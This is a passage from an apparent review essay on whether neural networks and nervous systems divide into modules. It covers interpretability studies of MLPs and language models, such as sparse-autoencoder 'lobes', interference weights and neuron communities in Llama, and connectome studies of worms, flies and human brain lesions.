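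The results were better for MLPs trained on CIFAR-10, which had two hidden layers of 60 neurons. In one of these networks, 25 links between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, whereas two layers of 60 neurons could have 3,600 links. In all five networks, the new basis needed fewer links than principal components did. It also isolated a single direction that separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole network could, while principal components spread this distinction over several directions. When the researchers set the single direction to its average value for the correct category, the network's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent, so the network uses it. But these networks were poor classifiers that probably relied on simple cues such as colour and brightness, so these results may not carry over to better ones.

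It didn't carry over to language models. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95 percent of the links while keeping the rise in loss below 0.1, though they consider a rise of 0.1 fairly large. They could remove nearly as many links between principal components. The first four features tracked a word's position in the text, but a random selection of the others was hard to interpret. The links through the attention and MLP layers were dense. The researchers found no evidence of modularity in either GPT-2 small or a much smaller model trained on children's stories.

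They suspect that the method failed because it allows at most one feature per dimension. This limit would matter in the four-feature example because no choice of three directions can give each feature its own node.

Sparse links between layers would be weak evidence of modules, since a well-chosen basis can make even random weights look modular. The theoretical paper's version of the basis does this for any linear layer. The intervention on the animal direction is more convincing evidence of modules.

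### Features that occur together

Li and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder instead, so they could have more features than dimensions. They studied about 16,000 features from the middle of Gemma-2-2b, a Google language model. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features were active in each block. The phi coefficient then measured how often two features occurred together:

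φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(n₁n₂(N − n₁)(N − n₂))

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks with both features, m₀₀ the number with neither, m₁₀ the number with only the first, and m₀₁ the number with only the second. The two features occur in n₁ and n₂ of the N blocks. If each occurs in 100 of 1,000 blocks, they would occur together in about 10 by chance, which gives a φ of 0. If they occur together in 50, φ is 0.44.

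Spectral clustering with two clusters separated features for code and mathematics from features for English text. With three clusters, it mainly split the English features into a group for dialogue and short messages and a group for scientific papers. The researchers call these groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain.

They then tested whether features in the same lobe also have similar directions. They clustered the features again by direction alone, and the agreement between the two clusterings was 954 standard deviations above that for randomly shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above what it achieved with random directions.

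Chance can't explain these results. But as with ResNet-34's n-cut, a result can be many standard deviations from chance and still be small, so these numbers don't show how cleanly the lobes separate. The lobes are also unsurprising, because a collection that contains both computer code and English prose will produce groups of features that occur together even if the model handles both with the same machinery. The match with direction is more informative about the model, but it might only mean that all features active on code share a common component. The tests didn't ablate a lobe or measure the connections between lobes, so they provide no evidence that lobes are modules in either the structural or the functional sense.

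Simple baselines can also match more elaborate ways of grouping features. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) represents each feature by a graph of the tokens that appear together near its activations, and clusters features with similar graphs. The clusters had a purity of 0.760, where 1 means that every cluster contains only one category of feature. Clustering by how often each token appeared gave 0.854. However, the graphs found a group of mostly alphabetic features that clustering by direction missed, and the paper presents them as a complement to token counts.

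A tight group of features might also be a single thing that the autoencoder has split up. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that when a model represents something as a curve or surface, autoencoders cover it with many small, partly redundant features. For example, a model might represent the time of year as a circle, with a dozen features each covering an arc. Treating those features as one unit, as the paper recommends, would be sensible. But they would cluster because they describe the same quantity, not because they work together as parts of a module.

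### Interference weights

The main obstacle to clustering features by their connections is that superposition affects weights as well as activations. Suppose the next layer should pass on each of the four features unchanged. The ideal graph has four links, one from each feature to its own copy. But the virtual weights also include −1/3 from each feature to the copies of the other three, so the graph has sixteen links. A third of each pair's connection weight leads to the other pair, even though the two tasks are unrelated.

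Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these unwanted links interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note from the AI company Anthropic. They define an interference weight as either the difference between a weight and its ideal value, or a weight whose removal would not raise the loss. In a toy network that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, the useful weights were similar in two training runs with different random seeds, but the interference weights were unrelated.

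Ignoring weak links won't always remove interference weights, because they aren't always small. To show this, the researchers trained a network that used only 16 dimensions to imitate a larger one with 128 features in eight separate blocks. Before training had fully converged, useful and interference weights overlapped in size. The researchers chose blocks for technical reasons, not to study modules, but a network like this would be a good test for clustering algorithms because its true modules are known.

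Attributions avoid part of the problem. In the four-feature example, a₁ on its own pushes the reading of b₁ below zero, and the ReLU removes the effect, so an attribution measured after the ReLU would be zero. Olah and colleagues say avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying attributions on one prompt at a time, but each graph then explains only that prompt. Checking every weight directly would take an enormous amount of computation, since ten million features have 100 trillion possible links. Olah and colleagues describe their findings as very preliminary, but think interference weights may be the main barrier to describing a whole model's circuits.

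In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input. They then wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so that weight could only make predictions worse.

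To find the weights that matter, the researchers estimated how much each one changed the model's output. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. But the graph was still dense. In a random sample, 47.6 percent of weights were helpful on average. Keeping just enough of them to preserve 90 percent of the total benefit would still leave about 8 million weights, nearly three times the model's parameter count.

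Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference probably won't be enough, and that a better basis is needed. Their results don't rule out modules, because a graph can be dense inside its modules and nearly empty between them. But an analyst can't expect to find modules just by deleting useless links.

### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version in which the parts are components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them to process each input. Unlike a mask, this method lets several components share the same weight.

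Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose weights have the rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). We can write it as the sum of two components:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Component 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

Component 2 contributes nothing when the two inputs are equal, and component 1 contributes nothing when they are opposite. If every input pair is either equal or opposite, only one component is needed for each pair. The layer's two rows, taken as separate parts, also add up to the original weights, but both would be needed for every pair. When the pairs are themselves mixtures of these two kinds, neither split has this advantage, and the choice between them is less clear.

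Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, address this ambiguity by tying each component to the features it reads or writes, and report that this makes the method practical on Qwen-3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 small components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. About 10,000 of them were used often enough to count as alive.

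Ten thousand components are too many to study without organizing them, so an analyst who decomposes a network still has to group the resulting units. Olah and colleagues also question the assumption that a network's weights are a sum of separate mechanisms. Suppose a network stores two features in one dimension with opposite signs and has to double both. A single weight of 2 is enough to double both, but adding the two doubling mechanisms would give a weight of 4. Olah and colleagues suggest that combining mechanisms may sometimes be closer to taking a maximum than a sum.

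### Groups of neurons in a large language model

The most thorough search for groups in a language model used neurons rather than learned features. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they estimated every neuron's influence on the predicted next token by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the token's log-probability changes with that activation. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer and linked neurons that appeared together much more often than expected. They then used the Leiden algorithm to divide the resulting graph into communities at six levels of detail.

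They tested the communities on new prompts, using KL divergence to measure how much an ablation changed the model's predictions (0 means no change). A community had to pass three tests in the same set of layers: removing it changed the prediction substantially, removing nearly all the neurons in those layers also changed it substantially, and keeping only the community and a few neurons that are almost always influential preserved it.

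One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing the other 86,006 neurons in those layers, while keeping these six and four that are always influential, gave only 0.053. Other communities close brackets, copy names from earlier in the text or add numbers.

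These tests are much stronger than co-occurrence, but the communities that pass them explain only a small part of what the model does. For 10.3 percent of prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. Each prompt had many chances to pass, because the researchers tried many communities and every combination of their layers. The rate for shuffled communities was about 3 percent, although the appendix describes that comparison as a separate, smaller experiment. Only 3.3 percent of prompts had a community that passed in twelve or more layers at once.

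The communities also may not be modules in the structural sense, since the method doesn't check whether they connect weakly to the rest of the network. At each level of detail, the algorithm puts every neuron in only one community, so it can split up mechanisms that share a neuron. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that undiscovered behaviours may depend on small groups of neurons too. Their results show that some groups of neurons can be found despite superposition. They also cite Arora and colleagues, who found that, for subject-verb agreement, circuits made of neurons can be as small and faithful as circuits made of autoencoder features.

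### Whether clearer groups made analysis easier

None of this work shows that clearer modules made a network easier to analyse. The local interaction basis comes closest to a test, because its developers compared two descriptions of the same networks. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the description with sparser links also isolated the animal direction better. In GPT-2 small, links were slightly sparser in some layers, but the features were no easier to interpret. Both comparisons concern sparsity, not how well the graph divides into modules. Shilov and colleagues gave many communities plausible descriptions, but mostly with a language model's help, and they warn that its labels may be wrong or too broad.

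Feature graphs make a fair test easier to run, because researchers wouldn't need to train networks matched for sparsity and accuracy. Two teams of analysts could make predictions about the same network. One team would see the network's features sorted into discovered modules, and the other would see them sorted into random groups of the same sizes.

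## What has the modularity of brain wiring explained about nervous systems?

Modularity has helped explain why nervous systems divide into groups of neurons and why injuries to some brain regions do damage far beyond the injured spot. It has explained much less about what the neurons in a group compute. Detailed wiring maps have explained more about this, at least in the fly's visual system, but the models built on them rely on the connections of individual neurons, not on modules.

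### How researchers map a nervous system

Researchers make a neuron-scale connectome by imaging a piece of tissue layer by layer with an electron microscope, tracing each neuron through the stack of images, and marking the synapses, the contacts where one neuron signals to another. Each neuron becomes a node in a graph, and the weight of the edge between two neurons is usually the number of synapses between them.

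The roundworm *C. elegans* was the first animal with a complete wiring map of its nervous system, which has only 302 neurons in the hermaphrodite and 385 in the male, according to *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* (2019). Researchers have since mapped much larger nervous systems. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, list whole-brain connectomes of the larval and adult fruit fly, and say that researchers are discussing one for the mouse. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, present a fly map that includes the nerve cord as well as the brain.

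Researchers can search these graphs for modules with the same methods they use on artificial networks. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* (Emmons, 2024) divides the worm's connectome into ten communities and matches them to broad categories of behaviour. An algorithm will divide any graph into communities, so the match to behaviour is more informative than the number of communities. But broad categories can be interpreted in many ways, and researchers would have to damage the communities one at a time to show whether the behaviours depend on them.

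Neurons that lie close together are more likely to connect, so a nervous system will contain clusters even if distance alone determines its wiring. A random baseline therefore has to account for distance. *Circuit analysis of the Drosophila brain using connectivity-based neuronal classification* (2023) accepts that position strongly influences the fly's connections, but argues that dividing its brain into anatomical regions is not enough to work out what the brain computes.

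### Modules in human brain scans

Nobody can trace every neuron in a human brain, so researchers look for modules among whole regions. They mostly use functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The resulting modules are groups of regions whose activity rises and falls together, whether or not the regions are directly connected. The same is true of modules in graphs built from an artificial network's activations.

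Gratton, Nomura and colleagues (2012), in *Focal Brain Lesions to Critical Locations Cause Widespread Disruption*, give a clear example of the procedure:

1. Scan people while they lie awake with no task.
2. Divide the brain into 90 regions and average the signal within each.
3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of regions.
4. Keep a fixed share of the pairs, those with the highest correlations, as edges of equal weight.
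5. Find the division with the highest modularity Q.

Ninety regions form 4,005 pairs, so keeping 15 percent leaves about 600 edges. The number of edges is fixed because Q depends on a graph's density, and a person whose correlations are higher overall would otherwise get a denser graph. The researchers repeated the analysis keeping 5 to 25 percent of pairs to check that the results didn't depend on the cut-off.

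In 24 healthy people, the average graph had four modules: fronto-parietal, centro-temporal, occipito-parietal and medial-temporal. The researchers measured how well this division fitted individuals on a scale from 0 for unrelated divisions to 1 for identical ones, and the average was 0.59. They call the modules consistent across people, but an average of 0.59 allows for considerable differences. Some of these could come from the search for modules, since many divisions of a graph can have nearly the same Q.

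### Why modules might evolve

Simon explained modular systems by the advantage of stable subassemblies. Biologists have similarly proposed that modular organisms adapt faster because they can change one part without disturbing the rest. But this advantage only appears when conditions change, and natural selection can't favour a trait because it will be useful later.

One solution, which Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005, is that conditions change often and in a particular way. In one task from their simulations of evolution, a network receives eight pixels and must recognize patterns in the left and right halves. The goal alternates between reporting whether both halves contain a pattern and reporting whether at least one does. A network with a separate detector for each half only has to change how it combines their answers, whereas a network that mixes the halves may have to change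 throughout. The networks became modular when the goal alternated but not when it stayed constant.

It isn't clear how often nature alternates goals like this. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015) adds that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and doesn't appear in some types of network.

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested a simpler explanation, that modules might appear as a side effect when selection removes unnecessary connections, even if the environment never changes. An animal has to build and maintain its connections and supply them with energy, and long ones delay signals. Liu and colleagues later used the same idea in BIMT.

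The researchers evolved networks on the eight-pixel task with the goal fixed at "both sides". Each of 50 trials in each condition started with random networks and ran for 25,000 generations, in which better networks left more randomly altered copies. In one condition, selection considered only how many of the 256 possible images a network got right. In the other, it also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Cost entered into selection only a quarter of the time, because performance presumably matters more to an animal. These are the medians and shares for the best network of each trial:

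| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Left and right inputs in different modules | 0% of trials | 56% of trials |
| One node solves the left half perfectly, another the right | 0% of trials | 39% of trials |

Penalizing connections made networks better at the task as well as more modular. Clune and colleagues suggest that performance improved because networks with fewer nodes and connections have fewer parameters to tune. They also searched for the best-performing network at every combination of modularity and total connection penalty. They found networks that performed perfectly throughout the range, which helps explain why selection for performance alone doesn't produce modules. However, the perfect networks with the lowest penalties were all modular.

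The researchers then switched networks that had mastered one goal to the other. Networks evolved with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to adapt from "both" to "either", compared with 65 for networks evolved without one. In the other direction, they needed 12, compared with about 222. Modules that evolved because they reduced connection costs therefore also made the networks more adaptable, and selection could favour that adaptability once the modules existed.

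Several controls support the role of the connection cost. Replacing it with a random number didn't produce the same benefit, so the benefit didn't come from just having a second objective. Counting connections instead of measuring their lengths worked about as well. Networks still had a Q of 0.35 when the positions of the inputs were scrambled, so the modules didn't depend on having the left pixels on the left. Networks also split into the expected modules on logic problems made of separate parts.

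The Q values should be interpreted more cautiously than the researchers interpret them. Connection costs left the networks with fewer connections, and Guimerà and colleagues showed that sparse graphs have a higher maximum Q by chance, so some of the rise from 0.18 to 0.42 could come from sparsity. Connection costs also raised Q on a task that can't be split, reporting whether any four of the eight pixels were on, and even among random networks, those with lower connection costs tended to be more modular. The separation of left from right inputs is better evidence, because sparsity alone probably wouldn't divide them so neatly.

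Connection costs also seem to explain why modules contain smaller modules. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2016) found that simulated networks evolved this hierarchy only when connections had a cost. Without that cost, hierarchy didn't evolve even when the task was hierarchical.

These experiments show that a wiring cost can produce modules, but they don't establish that it did so in animals. There is independent evidence that real nervous systems keep their wiring short, either by avoiding long connections or by placing neurons where they need less wiring. But Clune and colleagues expect modularity to have several causes, and their networks became more modular with both a wiring cost and alternating goals than with a wiring cost alone. They also mention an earlier study in which networks that learned during their lifetimes became more modular under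 a wiring cost, though other researchers did not get that result with different learning rules.

### Why some injuries do wide damage

Neurologists have long inferred the function of a brain region from what patients lose when it is damaged. Damage to the fusiform gyrus, for instance, can leave a person unable to recognize faces. But some small injuries cause broad problems that don't match the function of the damaged region. Modularity offers an explanation, because damage to a region that links several modules may disrupt all of them.

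Gratton and colleagues tested this in 35 patients with damage from strokes, head injuries or tumours. They gave each region two scores, calculated from the healthy people's average graph. The first, the participation coefficient, measures how widely a region's links spread across modules:

participation = 1 − Σ (kₛ / k)²

Here k is the region's number of links and kₛ is the number that go to module s. A region with ten links scores 1 − 1² = 0 if all ten go to one module, and 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 if five go to each of two modules. With four modules, the highest possible score is 0.75. The researchers use the term "connectors" for regions with high participation.

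The second score compares the number of links a region has inside its own module with the average for that module. Regions with high scores are hubs in the paper's terms, although other researchers use the word more loosely.

The researchers then gave each patient two damage scores, one for connectors and one for hubs. A region with a participation of 0.6 that had lost half its tissue contributed 0.3 to the connector score, and the researchers averaged these contributions over the patient's damaged regions. With these scores, they could test whether patients with more damage of either kind had less modular brains.

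Modularity fell with damage to connectors but not with damage to hubs. In patients with injuries on one side, the modularity of the undamaged hemisphere was also disrupted. Losing the signal from injured regions could by itself lower Q, but it wouldn't affect a graph made only of healthy tissue on the other side.

The patients also had lower modularity than the healthy group on average, but this comparison is much weaker. The patients' average age was 60, while the healthy group's was 24. The researchers also used different scanner settings for the two groups and scanned the patients for 10 minutes but the healthy people for about 43. Comparing patients with each other avoids most of these problems, although patients can also differ in age and in the size and cause of their injuries.

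The fall in the patients' modularity is surprising because deleting a region that links modules can raise it. Suppose a brain has two equal modules with 40 links inside them and 10 between them. The share inside is 0.8, and random placement would put half the links there, so Q is 0.3. Deleting a connector with six of the links between modules and two of the links inside leaves 4 between and 38 inside, and Q rises to about 0.4. *Investigating the network consequences of focal brain lesions* (2021) describes a framework in which damage to regions that link modules has this effect. Since modularity fell in the patients, the surviving regions must have changed how their activity varied together, which can't be predicted by just erasing the damaged part from a map of the brain.

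Lower modularity on a scan isn't itself a disability. The University of Iowa's *Research may help inform prognosis and rehabilitation efforts* summarizes a study by David Warren and colleagues (2014) of what patients could no longer do after brain damage. Nineteen patients had damage to one of six hubs whose activity correlated with several brain systems. Eleven others had damage to one of two locations that correlated with many individual regions. The researchers made this distinction because a region can correlate with many others simply by belonging to a large system. On average, patients in the first group had significant impairments in nine areas of cognition, including attention, perception, memory and language, while the second group's problems were more limited.

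The two studies make it plausible that links between modules are particularly important. But the second study had only 30 patients and two comparison locations, so other differences between the locations could matter. Injuries also cross the boundaries between regions and often extend into white matter, the bundles of long fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. Reber, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive impairment after focal brain lesions*, found that damage to densely connected white matter impaired cognition more than similar damage to hubs in grey matter, where the neurons' cell bodies are. *On the low dimensionality of behavioral deficits and alterations* likewise links the loss of modularity after a stroke to damage in white matter and deep grey matter. Some of the impairment attributed to hub damage may therefore come from damage to the white matter beneath the hub.

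This is probably the most practical result of research on brain modules, because it could help doctors predict how widely an injury will affect a patient. But it doesn't explain how a connector contributes to memory or language.

### Chemicals that change a circuit

A module's wiring doesn't determine its activity, even in very small circuits. Eve Marder and her colleagues showed this in the stomatogastric ganglion of crustaceans, a small group of neurons that produces the rhythm for muscles in the stomach. They found that the circuit changes its activity in response to neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond and how strongly they affect each other. *Women in Neuroscience* recounts that many researchers had assumed fixed connections gave such a circuit one predictable pattern of output.

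In a 2013 review, *From the connectome to brain function*, Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder argued that a wiring diagram describes many possible circuits, and that the chemicals present help determine which of them is active. The diagram alone shows which neurons can influence each other, but not which are doing so at a given moment.

In insects too, the organization that matters for a behaviour can come from the targets of chemical signals, which a map of synapses leaves out. *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network* (Diao, Elliott and colleagues, 2017) examines the sequence of movements with which a developing fruit fly sheds its old cuticle. Several chemicals, released one after another, control the sequence. The researchers mapped the neurons that respond to each chemical and found that they form layers in a hierarchy.

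This affects modularity because a module must interact only weakly with the rest of the network. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) maps the possible signals carried by neuropeptides, small proteins that can travel between neurons without a synapse. The map is based on which genes each neuron expresses and which peptides bind to which receptors. This network is dense and decentralized, with a large core of three communities, and some of its main hubs are little-studied neurons. Two neurons in separate communities of Emmons's synaptic map might therefore influence each other strongly through peptides.

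### Signals that depart from the wiring

The worm is the best animal for comparing wiring with activity, because researchers can stimulate its neurons one at a time. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) engineered worms whose neurons respond to a focused beam of light and glow when active. They stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded how the others in the head responded. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head.

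By a strict statistical standard, 1,310 pairs were functionally connected, meaning that stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. About 11 percent of these effects were inhibitory. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons with only an indirect route between them. But many directly wired pairs met a statistical standard for being functionally unconnected.

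Synapse counts cover only direct connections, but signals can also take indirect routes, so the researchers compared their measurements with a simulation of the whole network. The simulation used the strengths of the mapped connections and a guess, based on gene expression, about whether each was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, however, R² was below 0, which means that predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

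Wrong connection strengths and signs in the simulation could have caused this, so the researchers fitted both to the measured signals, without adding any connections. Agreement improved but was still poor. They then repeated the measurements in 18 mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides and some other chemicals from the small packets that store them. The mutants' signals agreed somewhat better with the wiring, as we would expect if some of the mismatch came from signals outside synapses.

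The neuron RID is one example. It has few outgoing connections, all weak, yet stimulating it activated three kinds of neuron that didn't respond in the simulation. All three have receptors for peptides that RID produces, and their responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. The researchers found another 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way. Some responded in less than a second, so peptides can carry fast signals as well as slowly adjust how neurons behave.

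These results may not generalize far. The engineered worms were much less active than normal ones, and the researchers held them still during recording. The simulation's assumptions about timing and other properties could be wrong. Diffusion works well in an animal as small as a worm but might be slower or weaker in a larger brain. Even so, the measurements alone show RID's effects and the wired pairs that didn't respond.

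The study compares signals with connections and paths, not with modules. A direct test of modularity would count how many of the 1,310 functional connections lie inside Emmons's ten communities, then compare that number with the count for other communities that have the same sizes and take up similar amounts of space in the worm. Even if wiring predicts individual responses poorly, it could still predict which groups of neurons mostly affect each other.

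### A microprocessor as a test animal

Even perfect measurements might not reveal what a module does. Neuroscientists can't easily check this in a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic microprocessor. It is a complex system that processes information, as a brain is, but people understand it at every level, and experimenters can record or destroy any part of it.

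The methods found patterns in the data but didn't recover how the chip processes information. The lesion results are the most relevant to modules. Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and tested whether the chip could still run each of three video games. Many removals made no difference and many stopped every game, but some stopped only one.

If one transistor is necessary only for the first game and another only for the second, the experimenters have found a double dissociation. This doesn't show that the chip has a transistor for each game, because every transistor is a simple switch, and some games happen to use an operation that others don't. The experimenters' list of functions was wrong because they divided the chip's behaviour into games, while its designers divided it into operations such as adding and storing numbers.

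The chip is also modular by design, with different areas for arithmetic, storage and control, so it is an awkward example for anyone who hopes that modules make a system understandable. Knowing the boundaries of the arithmetic unit would help an analyst by showing where to look, but the analyst would still need the idea of binary addition to understand what happens there.

The comparison between a chip and a brain has limits. Removing one transistor is more drastic than removing one neuron from a large group that can partly compensate, and evolution may not produce a layout as tidy as an engineer's. The study shows only that these methods can mislead.

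### Predicting activity from wiring and a task

The best evidence against this pessimism is a model of the fly's visual system that predicted the activity of individual cell types without using any recordings of neurons. Lappalainen and colleagues argue that a circuit's wiring and its task may together be enough to determine how it works, though neither is enough alone.

They combined partial electron microscope maps into a connectome of 64 cell types involved in detecting motion. The fly's eye is a grid of nearly identical columns, so they repeated the pattern of connections across 721 columns. The model has 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections, but only 734 adjustable numbers, because all neurons of a type share the same properties and all connections between two types have the same strength per synapse. They used gene expression to infer whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory.

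The researchers then trained the 734 numbers by gradient descent so that the simulated neurons could detect motion in video clips. They did this 50 times from different starting points and compared the ten best models with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Cell types differ in whether they respond more to light getting brighter or darker, and the median prediction of the ten models was correct for all 32 types whose preference is known. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect motion, with subtypes for four directions, and predicted that the neurons feeding into them don't.

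To find out which information mattered, the researchers left some of it out:

| Information given to the model | Brighter or darker | Whether a cell detects motion | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring, signs and task | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Wiring and signs, no task | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Signs and which neurons connect, but not the number of synapses, plus task | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
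| Only which cell types connect, plus task | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The signs of the connections (excitatory or inhibitory) are enough to predict whether a cell prefers light or dark, probably because each inhibitory step reverses the response. Predicting which direction of motion it prefers requires knowing how strong the connections from neighbouring columns are, because detecting motion means comparing signals from nearby points at slightly different times.

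The fly model succeeded on a very different test from the one used for the worm, so the two results may not conflict. The fly model covers a regular circuit with one well-studied task, and the researchers mostly checked which stimuli each cell type prefers. The worm simulation covered most of the head, had no task to fit, and had to predict the size of every response. Signals outside synapses may also matter less for quick visual responses, although the fly study didn't test this.

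### Limits of models built on connectomes

The same wiring and task allowed several solutions. When Lappalainen and colleagues grouped their 50 models by how one motion detector, T4c, responded to natural scenes, they found three clusters. T4c correctly preferred upward motion in one cluster (average task error 5.297), preferred downward motion in another (5.316), and had no preferred direction in the third (5.357). The correct cluster's error was less than half a percent lower than that of the cluster with the opposite preference. Without recordings from real flies, this difference would be weak evidence for choosing between them.

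However, measuring a few neurons can also reveal how others behave. In the downward models, two neurons that feed into T4c had also swapped their preferences for light and dark, so knowing T4c's real direction was enough to rule out the wrong preferences for those two. Models like this may be most useful for choosing which neuron to record next.

The researchers also tested when their approach should work. They built artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, then trained new networks on the same task, copying which neurons were connected but not the strengths of the connections. The typical correlation between the responses of the original neurons and their copies was 0.85 when only 10 percent of possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80 percent did. Sparse wiring rules out more possible networks and leaves fewer strengths to guess. When the researchers also gave the new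 networks rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

This is sparsity again, not modularity. The test networks had randomly placed connections and no built-in modules, so modules weren't necessary for the improvement.

In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) similarly note that even the best available wiring data don't fully determine a realistic model, and they use observed activity to narrow the possibilities. The fly models would also benefit from stricter random controls. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, such controls removed most of the apparent performance advantage of a connectome's wiring.

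Research on the worm has moved towards smaller, better-measured systems. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates a core group of neurons that control movement. The authors stimulated each simulated neuron in turn and compared the resulting map of signals with measurements by Randi and colleagues. Without stimulation, the neurons for moving forward settled at higher activity than those for reversing, so the simulated worm has a built-in tendency to go forward.

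### Where modules fit in

None of the fly model's predictions used modules. Its most important groups are cell types. Neurons of one type have similar connections and do the same job in different columns, but they don't need to connect to each other. An algorithm that looks for strong connections inside groups would more likely group neurons from the same column, even though they belong to many types.

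The model also shows that a coarse grouping can hide the details that make a circuit understandable. Merging the four subtypes of T4 into one type, and the four of T5 into another, did not worsen its predictions. But merging all cell types into three groups (excitatory, inhibitory and the few mixed types) made its predictions about as poor as those of an untrained model.

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) also worked at the same level of detail. He inferred from connections alone that six cell types in the fly's visual system probably detect the orientation of edges, which would help the fly recognize shapes. Experimenters can test this by recording from those cells.

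Modules could still help at the scale of a whole brain, where nobody can reason about every connection. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) treats the fly's brain as a linear system and calculates the patterns its activity would follow. It reports that small, independent sets of neurons describe this activity best, and that stimulating one set has little effect on neurons outside it. Such a brain resembles Simon's nearly decomposable systems, which is surprising because other studies have found short paths between almost any two neurons in the fly.

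Such patterns develop independently of each other in almost any linear system, even one with random connections, so their independence is not very informative. It is more informative that each pattern involves only a few neurons, which didn't have to be the case. According to the paper, an earlier clustering of part of the fly's brain recovered well-known circuits, but it isn't clear whether those circuits perform distinct computations. To find out, researchers would have to stimulate neurons in a living fly, as Randi and colleagues did in the worm, and see whether the effects stay inside the predicted groups.
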